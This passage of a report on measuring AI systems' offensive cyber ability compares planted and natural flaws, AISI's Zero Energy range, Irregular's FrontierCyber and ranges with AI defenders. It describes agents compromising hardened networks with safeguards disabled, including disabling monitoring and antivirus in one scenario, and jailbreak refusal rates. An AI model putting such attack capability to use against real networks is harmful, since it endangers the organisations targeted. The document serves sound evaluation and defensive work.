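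Many of the inserted bugs were also triggered when part of the input matched a fixed number. The fuzzer AFL found only 15 of 861 inserted bugs without help. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655, but still none of the natural bugs. A tool can therefore do much better on planted bugs by exploiting how the builders made them.

These fuzzers were much simpler than today's AI systems. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems searched real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA first reported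 70 planted flaws, which made the detection rate 77%, but later corrected the total to 63.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), counted 25. Neither count can be converted to a success rate, because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained. The systems did about as well on real flaws as on planted ones if there were 30, but missed nearly all of them if there were 1,000. Evaluators plant weaknesses mainly because the number of real ones is unknown, which also makes the resulting bias hard to measure.

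In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and only one real one, in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024). The larger share of real flaws found in the final suggests that the systems were getting better at finding them, but the organisers also used many more programs there, so there were more flaws to find.

The repair rate for real flaws can be measured without knowing how many the code contains, because it counts only the flaws that were found. DARPA says that the finalists had similar success with planted flaws in C and Java, the competition's two programming languages. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that they repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws found in Java and none of the six found in C. These numbers are small, but nobody would have expected such a gap from the results on planted flaws alone.

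Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzing, without any AI, under good laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had deliberately made many of the flaws in three programs easy to find, to test whether the systems could repair flaws and recognise duplicates. A reader who sees only "86% found" could therefore mistake it for a measure of how well AI finds difficult flaws.

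The competition also shows how planting flaws can narrow the search. In some challenges, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program. The change was between 163 and 1,407 lines long when the organisers had planted a flaw, but ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million when they had planted nothing and hoped the systems would find a real flaw. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in these challenges, where the systems could see roughly where to look from the list of changed lines.

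### The Booz Allen index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) draws a much sharper contrast. The US consulting firm tested 18 American and Chinese models and published a ranking called the Cyber Weapon Index in September. Half of each model's score measures how far it gets through a company network. The other half measures whether it can find vulnerabilities in compiled software, which is machine code without the source text that programmers wrote.

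The software test used a small program with one planted flaw and a large production library with a genuine flaw that the models hadn't seen before. Models of every kind scored "near ceiling" on the planted flaw, but all nine "frontier API models" (advanced models accessed through a provider's online service) scored zero on the genuine one. One leading model analysed the vulnerable component correctly but decided that it was safe. If it had been certain that the library contained a flaw, it would have had a reason to look at that component again.

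Booz Allen doesn't name the nine models, and its account seems inconsistent. It states in the same paragraph that Anthropic's most advanced models identified the genuine flaw and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zero applies to the scoring rather than to every attempt. Mythos may also not have been one of the nine. Mythos's overall score for vulnerability research was 74, which would be hard to reach with a zero on the genuine flaw unless the planted one counted for most of the score.

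In the published ranking, eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability research score of zero, even though that score is supposed to include the planted flaw that models found easily. Either Booz Allen left these models out when it described the results as near the ceiling, or the planted flaw added little or nothing to the score. The result therefore supports a claim about nine unnamed models, but not the claim that no model could find the genuine flaw.

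The test also changed the size of the code along with the type of flaw. The planted flaw was in a small program and the genuine one was in a large library, so the models may have failed because they had far more code to search. The test had only one flaw of each kind, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better test would hide a planted flaw of similar subtlety in the same library. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attackers, as The Next Web points out.

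The September result is already out of date. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated on 28 October, covers 30 models and puts Claude Opus 5 first, with the highest score so far for finding vulnerabilities in real software. Other evidence suggests that the best models now find many natural flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners used Mythos to check software. The project claims to have found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Organisations published about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. In July, according to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into the AI company Hugging Face.

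These results don't give a detection rate because the number of undiscovered flaws is unknown. But they show that the zeros in the September report did not reflect a general limit on what AI models can do.

### Why code is only a partial guide to networks

Planted flaws in code and planted weaknesses in networks share some problems. Both guarantee there is something to find, and both tend to be in places the builder could reach and check. But the difference in difficulty between planted and natural flaws in code may not hold for networks.

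Many network weaknesses, such as reused passwords and excessive permissions, lie outside the code and can be obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. The hard part is often finding that place among thousands of accounts and machines, and then combining several small weaknesses into an attack path. An agent that is poor at reading machine code might still be good at this.

Booz Allen's figures support the distinction. Of the eight models that scored zero for vulnerability research in the September ranking, seven still got into the company's test network. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for vulnerability research (20 against 39) but slightly more on the network (56 against 53). Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, it also gained full control of the network.

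Many people and programs have already searched widely used software libraries for flaws, so the natural flaws that remain tend to be hard to find, and are likely harder than planted ones. Few people have searched a particular company's internal permissions, where an easy mistake may have gone unnoticed for ten years, so natural flaws in a neglected network may be easier to find than planted ones.

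The AI Cyber Challenge also differs from a network attack because a system that found one flaw still had the others to find, while a network attacker can ignore every other path once one has worked. The "five paths" example above therefore has no close equivalent in a test that counts bugs, and we can't tell from the low scores on natural bugs how much extra paths would help an attacker.

### Ways to reduce the bias

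The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use unpublished weaknesses. Most of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were new ones that the organisers made by hand and modelled on old vulnerabilities. AgentCyberRange's web tasks combine newly invented flaws, published ones, and real ones that were undisclosed when the researchers built the benchmark. With this mixture, evaluators can report a separate score for each type. If an agent does much better on published weaknesses than on unpublished ones of similar difficulty, memory is a likely explanation.

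Handmade weaknesses can also contain clues that they were planted. At least three of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking puzzle. Once a benchmark is public, evaluators have to replace its weaknesses or compare only models whose training data ends before its release. Zhang and colleagues did the latter in their experiments on repairing the flaws, using a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose training data ended in October 2024, before the competition's final.

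Decoys, which are fully patched machines, make the search more realistic. Liu, Huang and colleagues mixed vulnerable machines with decoys running common software such as WordPress, and didn't tell the agent how many were vulnerable. They built versions with one vulnerable machine, with several, and with only vulnerable machines. Comparing an agent's results across such versions shows how much the density of weaknesses affects its score, provided the vulnerable machines are equally difficult. The seven models they tested did much worse in multi-machine networks than on single machines, but these were models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini. Some of the networks also required the agent to attack one machine through another, so decoys weren't the only added difficulty.

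A decoy has to look worth attacking. If every vulnerable machine runs an old version of a program and every decoy runs the latest one, an agent can tell them apart by version number. It would be better for some decoys to run old versions that another setting makes safe, and for some vulnerable machines to run new versions with a configuration mistake.

Evaluators can also include ranges with no known solution. An agent then can't assume there is something to find, and the test shows whether it reports a false success or stops at a reasonable point. Eight of the scored challenges in the AI Cyber Challenge had no planted flaw. The organisers also sent the systems 13 security alerts to check, of which eight were real and five were false. The two teams whose results Zhang and colleagues give in full judged ten and nine of them correctly, only slightly better than the eight that a system would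 get right by believing every alert.

Evaluators can't easily be sure that a range has no solution, because agents sometimes find weaknesses that the builders didn't know about. "No known solution" is the more accurate label, and evaluators should check each claimed success by hand. They should also report two success rates, one for all ranges and one for those with a proven path. If 20 of 100 ranges have no known solution and an agent solves 60 of the other 80, the two rates are 60% and 75%. The first is closer to what would happen on real networks if about a fifth of them actually have no path, and the second is a better measure of the agent's skill.

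To choose that proportion well, builders need to know how common different weaknesses are. An evaluator could take a few hundred reports from security firms that test clients' networks, record which weaknesses and attack paths each one describes, and build ranges with the same proportions. An easier option is to keep the existing ranges and weight each type of result, as in the formula above. If 80% of the networks in the reports had a familiar path, 15% had only an unfamiliar one and 5% had none, the agent with a 90% score on familiar paths would have an expected success rate of 75% instead of 60%.

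Even a sample of 100 randomly chosen networks would help. If 60 of them had a familiar path, the true share would probably be between about 50% and 70%. But companies that pay for an assessment are not a random sample, since they may care more about security than others or may have just had a breach. The reports also omit paths that the testers missed, and testers often stop when they reach their objective, so counting only the reported paths would underestimate the number of ways through a network.

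The reports also need to show which weaknesses occur together. Two companies might each have five weaknesses, but in one they could join up into several complete paths, while in the other they could all be dead ends. If a builder placed each weakness at random according to how common it is, the range would have a realistic number of weaknesses but possibly a very unrealistic number of paths.

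## Testing on networks with no planted attack path

Evaluators can avoid the problems of planted attack paths by building a network to good security practice, asking experts to look for ways through it, and fixing whatever the experts find. They then give an agent an objective and no hints. If the agent succeeds, it has found an attack path that nobody planted.

AISI ran a test on a staging copy of its own research platform, where nobody had added weaknesses for an agent to find. Zero Energy takes the same approach with a fictional company, which let AISI choose how strong the defences were.

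### Gains and costs

When no attack path has been planted, an agent has to find its own, as attackers on real networks do. There may not be one, which removes one reason planting raises scores. The model also can't have read a solution, because none exists until an agent finds it, although the model may have read a lot about the software in the range.

The agents also behaved in ways AISI had not seen in any earlier range. According to Help Net Security, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The models were newer, which may explain part of the change, but the range probably contributed too, because an agent that can finish a task with standard tools has little reason to make its own.

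The main drawback of testing on networks with no planted attack path is that failures are hard to interpret, as they are on live networks. Partial progress is also harder to score. AISI can count how many of the 32 planned steps an agent completes on The Last Ones, but a network with no planted path has no such list of steps.

The method also takes a lot of expert labour. Builders have to close every route they can think of, and they need other experts to look for the ones they missed. When builders plant a path, they have to make it work and close only the shortcuts they notice.

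Any attack path through a network with no planted path is unintended, so builders should decide before the test which flaws count. An agent that exploits a mistake a real company's administrators could have made has passed the test, but one that exploits a mistake in equipment that exists only to run the range has bypassed it. Evaluators who decide which flaws count after seeing the results may choose whatever favors the outcome they want.

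### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers considered how attackers might approach the network and planned defences accordingly. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a second-hand account that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the objective.

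A design review examines the plan of a network, though, so it can miss mistakes made when setting up the machines. That may be how the router error got through. AISI's own review missed it too, according to Diario TI.

The split into three Active Directory forests is meant to stop an attacker who takes over the corporate forest from automatically controlling the research one. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, so they don't need to type their most powerful passwords on ordinary office machines. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to read or alter. Staff accounts use single sign-on, and the machines run automated protection software.

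The agents started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. They could connect to the network but had no login for any of the three forests. Success was easy to check by comparing the scrambled password an agent submitted with the research administrator's. AISI kept the internet off during the runs. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

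### What the three models achieved

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so AISI reasonably excluded it. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate only to 92%.

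GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Several headlines used the five-hour figure, but the median run took nearly three times as long. The costs cover only model use, not the staff and computers needed to run the test. Even so, they would hardly deter a criminal who had access to such a model without safeguards.

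AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still in development. AISI knew the network best, yet it badly overestimated how long the range would go unsolved. Without a known solution, builders have little besides their own judgment to estimate difficulty.

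### How each condition affected the result

Disabling the models' cyber safeguards made success more likely than with the public products. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those protections don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the best models by four to six months.

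*No active defender.* The lack of a security team also made success more likely, perhaps by a lot. A team would have had more than half a day to notice something during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and nearly two days during GPT-6 Astra's. Experiments on hardened services may leave unusual traces. According to Diario TI, Haigh says that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

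There is some evidence that the newer models' progress doesn't extend to hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 22 short tasks. The average success rate on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the rate on evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence about how either model would fare against an experienced team.

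One of the Windows protections AISI had to switch off was Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets in a separate protected area so that an intruder who controls a machine can't easily copy them. Leaving it out probably made lateral movement easier. AISI would have to run the same network on equipment that supports Credential Guard to find out how much easier. The omission makes the range a more realistic model of networks at companies that don't use Credential Guard.

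The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so their software was more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. This could only have helped the agents, though perhaps not by much, because they couldn't go online to read about newly published vulnerabilities. They would have had to know about a flaw from training or find it themselves. Real attackers can look things up, so the lack of internet access made the test harder in this respect.

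AISI's network had no cloud services or real users. AISI acknowledges that a network run entirely on a company's own machines is unusual today. How leaving out cloud identity services affects the score is unclear, as it is for AgentCyberRange. The lack of careless users and half-forgotten systems probably lowered an agent's chance of success, while the network's small size raised it.

The agents had to obtain one administrator's scrambled password, and the run ended there. This left out the last part of some real attacks. An attacker who wanted the company's research, for example, would still have had to find it and get it out unnoticed. The objective was also harder than some real attacks, since a criminal might have been satisfied with a few payroll files from a less protected machine.

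The router error clearly made success easier, because it let the models skip the outward-facing machines. But it gave them no logins, so they still had to get past the inner defences.

Every run had the same router error, so the twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, but not how often it would find such a flaw on others. The error arguably made the range more realistic, since companies also misconfigure routers and their reviewers also miss the mistakes, but AISI didn't intend to test that.

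### How AISI and the NCSC interpret the result

AISI's phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" is sound when applied to the models, because they should be able to do at least as much on the same network with better tools or human guidance. Engadget also quotes AISI as saying that the models' novel behaviour suggests capabilities beyond those it reported.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could succeed far less than 100% of the time against hardened companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes only that the models could compromise "a more secure network" than the one in The Last Ones without human help.

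The NCSC is more concerned with what companies might infer from the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh cautions that it doesn't extend to every hardened organisation and provides no evidence of a model evading a capable security team. He also points out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

That last remark is the best reason for an ordinary company to take the result seriously. If an agent can defeat separate account forests and a dedicated administration workstation, a company with neither has cause to worry. But networks can't be ranked on a single scale of security. A company with careless administrators and an excellent monitoring team would be weaker than Zero Energy in one respect and stronger in another.

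In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. He advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He tells companies to remove unnecessary internet access, patch vulnerabilities within hours, and monitor continuously for intrusions. He says they should replace or disconnect exposed systems they can't patch or monitor, and until then assume that attackers may already have compromised those systems.

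Much of this advice concerns the boundary with the internet, which Zero Energy ended up not testing. The case for that part rests on other evidence, including years of attacks by humans, and Haigh says none of the advice is new. The result supports the advice on monitoring more directly, because it shows how far an agent can get through good preventive measures when nobody responds.

### Interpreting a failure when no solution is known

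When a network has no planted attack path, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent failed because it was too weak or because the network had no way through. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, every run would have failed and AISI would not have known which explanation was correct.

A simple model with invented figures shows how much information the evaluator loses this way. A strong agent finds an existing path in 80% of runs, and a weak one in 10%. Before the test, the evaluator considers the agent equally likely to be strong or weak. If a path exists with probability q and the agent finds an existing path with probability d, the probability that a run fails is 1 − qd.

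| Range | Strong agent fails | Weak agent fails | Chance the agent is weak, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path certainly exists (q = 1) | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| A path may exist (q = 0.5) | 60% | 95% | 61% |

A success raises the chance that the agent is strong to 89% on both ranges, because a strong agent is eight times as likely to succeed as a weak one whatever the value of q. So the evaluator loses a lot of information only when agents fail.

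Repeating the run on the second range doesn't help. If the runs are independent whenever a path exists, the chance that the agent is weak is 56% after twelve straight failures, lower than after one. By then there is about an 88% chance that the range has no path, in which case the agent would fail whether or not it was weak. On a range with a proven path, twelve failures would make it almost certain that the agent was weak.

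When the Astra models succeeded, AISI learned that the range contained an attack path and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it. Evaluators should therefore keep an exact copy of any range that no agent has solved, including its errors, so that they can reinterpret old failures when a better agent is available.

But the path AISI now knows about begins with the unintended access, so it doesn't prove that anyone could get through from the starting position AISI intended for the models. Mathur reports that AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a future model succeeds from the inside and fails from the outside, AISI will know which part of the attack stopped it, but not whether the outer defences have a weakness that a better model could find.

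Evaluators can also narrow down why an agent found no attack path. They can pay human experts to attack the range for several weeks, or search it with a program that, like AEGIS, has full access to every machine. Neither method can prove that no path exists, but a path is less likely if a thorough search finds nothing. Evaluators can also plant one weakness in a copy of the network. If the agent finds it there but fails on the original, they at least know that the tools were working and the agent was capable of a reasonable search.

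### FrontierCyber and tests on real products

Irregular has tried to deal with the same problem by using many targets instead of one. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which took six months to build. The targets are real, current products, such as phones and databases, with no planted flaws and, with some exceptions, their usual defences in place. The model receives a security goal and a starting point. Depending on the challenge, it may have to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

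Since nobody knows how hard an unsolved target is, Irregular predicts the difficulty before the run. It considers how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already examined the product, how often they found flaws, and how strong the defences are. Each challenge then goes into one of four bands. On the same version of the benchmark, the two models Irregular compared had these success rates:

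| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difficulty bands predicted these results poorly. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results hardly differed between the first three bands. Either what makes a product hard for human experts affects these models less, or some of the "easier" products had no reachable flaw. Failing an Easy challenge is therefore not strong evidence that a model lacks basic skills.

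Nobody knows how many of the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed have a solution, so its 38% success rate could be close to the highest possible or far below it. This doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models faced the same targets. If the 34 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol solved are all among the 86 that GPT-6 Astra solved, then GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40% of the challenges now known to be solvable.

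FrontierCyber records partial progress with markers that a model should be able to see only after getting past a defence. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone and asks the model to attack the browser, which shouldn't be able to see the phone's other apps. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal. Range builders could put similar markers in each segment of a network without planting a path between them. They would then know whether a failed run stopped at the outer defences or close to the objective.

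Real products change, so Irregular ties each result to a dated snapshot of the software versions, settings and scoring rules. A success can also spoil a challenge for later tests, because Irregular reports new flaws to the people responsible for the product, who then fix them. Once the details are public, the old version tests whether a model can use a known flaw, and the fixed version may have no solution.

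Testing a product shows whether an agent can find flaws in software that people use. The target is realistic as long as the product has its normal settings. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in products including a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile device. Those vulnerabilities matter to any organisation that uses the products, whereas a flaw that an agent finds in Zero Energy's configuration may exist nowhere else. In one browser test, however, Irregular had disabled an important layer of protection, so the flaw that the model found would not have been enough to take over a normally configured browser.

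A product test shows much less about how an agent moves through a company's network, because the agent doesn't have to work out which account has access to which machine, or combine a weak permission in one place with a forgotten password in another. An agent's skill at these two kinds of task can differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's short network-attack tasks but never completed the long attack on Zero Energy.

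The two tests' results also seem to conflict on hardened targets. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". According to Constantin, AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

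Irregular's and AISI's results can both be right, because Irregular tested hardened products and AISI tested hardened networks. The maker of a browser can spend years removing flaws from one program, while a company has to combine hundreds of programs and accounts safely. Results also depend on how the test is set up. In assessments led by human experts, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The model's failures in Irregular's tests therefore don't establish that it can't break into hardened products, and its successes in AISI's tests don't establish that it can break into every hardened network.

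## Adding users and defenders

Most of the simulated networks described so far have no users or defenders, so nobody logs in, opens an email or notices that something is wrong. Some of these absences make an attack easier and others make it harder.

### What an empty network lacks

On a working network, staff and programs constantly produce logins, file transfers and error messages, and defenders have to notice an attack among them. In a range without simulated users, nearly everything in the logs comes from the agent, so detection tools catch it more easily than they would on a real network. If the range has no detection tools either, the lack of background activity makes little difference, except that the agent can't watch other people's traffic to learn which machines matter.

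Users also leave behind things that help an attacker, such as passwords in files and open sessions. The agent's task is harder without them. In two of the undefended networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attack agent moved between machines almost entirely with passwords that were factory defaults, reused, or stored somewhere it could read. Users can also be deceived. In another run from the same experiments, the agent sent 21 phishing emails to a network that had no users to open them, so their failure is not evidence of how well phishing would work on a real company.

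An agent clearly benefits when no one responds to its actions, because it can guess passwords thousands of times with no consequence except the time spent. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts.

### Background activity and the DARPA evaluations

In 1998 an IBM group in Zurich considered generating normal activity by modelling how users and servers behave, running the test suites that operating-system developers use, or replaying recorded traffic. It found all three difficult. Today a language model could play an employee who reads email and edits documents, which would give more variety than a script but make two runs harder to compare.

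Whichever method they choose, builders have to show that the simulated activity resembles real activity in ways that affect detection. The best-known tests that didn't show this were two that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999 to compare intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for attacks. Real traffic raised privacy problems, so the researchers generated both the attacks and the background traffic. They said the background traffic resembled samples taken at Air Force bases over several months.

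McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that they had published almost nothing to support this. The tests scored each system by how many attacks it caught and how many false alarms it raised. False alarms come entirely from background traffic, so unrealistic background traffic can make a poor system look good. But no one had published a comparison of the false alarms that systems raised on synthetic and real traffic.

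McHugh found several reasons to expect false alarm rates to differ between the simulated base and a real network. On the four days of data he checked, the base produced between 9 and 51 kilobits of traffic per second, though it supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. A system that raises false alarms in proportion to traffic would raise at least ten times as many in that building as on the simulated base. Real internet traffic also contains a lot of harmless garbage, such as malformed packets from badly written software, which can look like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had considered including it in 1998, and the 1999 test added only a little.

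The attacks had similar problems. Probes, in which someone checks what a network exposes, were by far the most common hostile activity at the time, but they made up only about a fifth of the 300 or so attacks in the data. In the test phase, 85 attacks targeted just three machines. A developer who noticed this pattern during training could have reduced the system's false alarms by telling it to watch only those machines, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

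He also didn't claim that the results were wrong. He wrote "Perhaps and perhaps not" about whether the artificial setting mattered, but he put the burden of proof on the evaluators, who could have run a pilot study first. An evaluator using a range today can do a similar check before reporting that a security product detected an agent within five minutes, by running the product on the simulated background alone and on a sample of real company traffic. If it raises two false alarms a day on the simulated background and 300 on the real traffic, a real team might not have looked at the alert about the agent for hours.

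### Leftover sessions in a lateral-movement test

Simulated traffic doesn't give an agent the opportunities that users leave behind, so builders have to add those separately. Mamun and colleagues did this in *Autonomous Adversary*, a May 2026 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They built an isolated Windows network with Active Directory, several segments, endpoint protection (security software on each machine) and leftover administrator credentials. In the first of two scenarios, an administrator is still logged in to a workstation that the agent controls, and the agent has to use this to reach a protected file on another machine. The second, longer scenario involves a recovered password, a second machine and a badly protected shared folder.

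The experiments covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in three modes. In the first mode, the agent followed an expert's list of tasks. In the second, it received background information about the network but made its own plan. In the third, it had only the objective and whatever it could discover. A second copy of the model judged whether each task had succeeded.

Three models completed all nine tasks of the first scenario when given the expert's plan, in 17 to 33 minutes. With no help, the best run completed 16 of the 20 tasks the agent had set itself, took 199 minutes and never reached the file. No model completed more than six of the ten tasks in the second scenario, even with an expert's plan. These figures come from the best of several runs, so they don't give a success rate. The percentages for the three modes aren't comparable, because an agent that writes its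 own list can split the same work into 9 tasks or 20. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 planned to get the administrator's credentials and failed, but still read the file by another route.

The open session makes the network more realistic, but it stays open all the time, so the agent can use it whenever it likes. A real administrator logs off. A builder could reproduce this with a script that opens and closes sessions to match working hours. The agent would then have to wait for a session or happen to arrive during one.

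Nobody was defending the network, which probably affected the results more. In the first scenario, the expert's plan began with switching off monitoring and antivirus protection on a machine, which took one agent four attempts. Another agent needed nine attempts at a single task. A security team might well have noticed that a machine's protection had suddenly stopped. Mamun and colleagues leave detection to future work but note that their agents left many of the traces that security products look for.

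### RAND's case for active defenders

Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, show why tests without defenders are becoming less informative. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI chatbots. The chatbots made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three complete attack chains, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for more technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains.

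RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

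This is good evidence that the challenges no longer stop an unskilled person with an agent, although the researchers didn't repeat the trial with actual novices. It's much weaker evidence that novices could attack a defended company, because the targets were passive and the agent never had to hide. A novice may also be unable to tell when an agent is doing something that will get them caught.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because the simpler tests are now too easy for agents and because AI may also be helping defenders, which an attack-only test can't measure. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. They also found that one model took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same target, which is a good reason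 to reset the range completely between runs.

### Levels of defence

A range can be useful without a full security team. Each step up from an undefended network lets testers answer another question, but usually makes the runs harder to repeat.

| Defence | What an evaluator can measure | Cost in repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the agent can carry out the attack at all | None, if the range resets fully |
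| Logging only | What traces the agent left, and when someone could first have noticed | Almost none, because logs don't interfere with the attack |
| Automated endpoint protection | Whether the agent can get past standard security software | Small, if the builder fixes the software version and its detection rules |
| Scripted response | Whether the agent can finish before a fixed reaction, or recover from it | Small, although an agent or its developers may learn the script |
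| AI defender | How the agent copes with an opponent that adapts | Large, because both sides vary and the defender's model may be withdrawn |
| Human security team | Whether the attack works against trained people | Largest, because teams differ, learn and can't be reset |

Logging is usually the most worthwhile addition because it takes few resources and evaluators can analyse the same logs later with other detection tools. AISI got some of this benefit by testing agents on a copy of its own cloud platform that had the usual detection systems. Zero Energy had endpoint protection but, as Help Net Security reports, no human or AI to respond to what it found.

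A scripted defender might disconnect a machine 30 minutes after a serious alert. This is crude, but every agent faces the same defender. An AI defender is less predictable, so an evaluator needs more runs to tell a better attacker from a lucky one. Anyone comparing attack agents over several years also has to keep the defender's model the same. Otherwise, a falling score could mean that attackers got worse or that defenders got better. A model the evaluator can store and run on its own computers is safer for this than one a company may retire.

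Human teams already train on ranges. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes plans for the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams defend systems against live attacks. Its new power-generation range was to have about 100 virtual machines and close to 70 physical industrial devices, with 16 teams defending it. The exercise would let evaluators observe 16 different defences, but they couldn't test one team repeatedly from the same starting point, because it would remember the previous attack. The teams also know that an attack is coming, whereas a real team may not expect one after a quiet month.

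### What AI defenders changed

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, is the most detailed experiment with AI defenders. It first tested attack agents without defenders on two commercial training networks from Hack The Box. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the two-machine network in 77 minutes, and Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags on the 15-machine network. Also without defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight MHBench networks.

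The researchers then used Opus 4.6 as the attacker in four networks, with and without defenders. Two were MHBench networks with a limit of 60 minutes per run. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. Scenario A imitates a technology company with about 20 machines, and Scenario B imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

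On MHBench, the researchers tried three arrangements: a defender on one important machine, a defender on every machine, and a central defender with full control of the network. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the defender knew the layout, had the administrator passwords and could read the monitoring systems. It also started 30 minutes before the attacker, which received only the addresses of the outermost machines.

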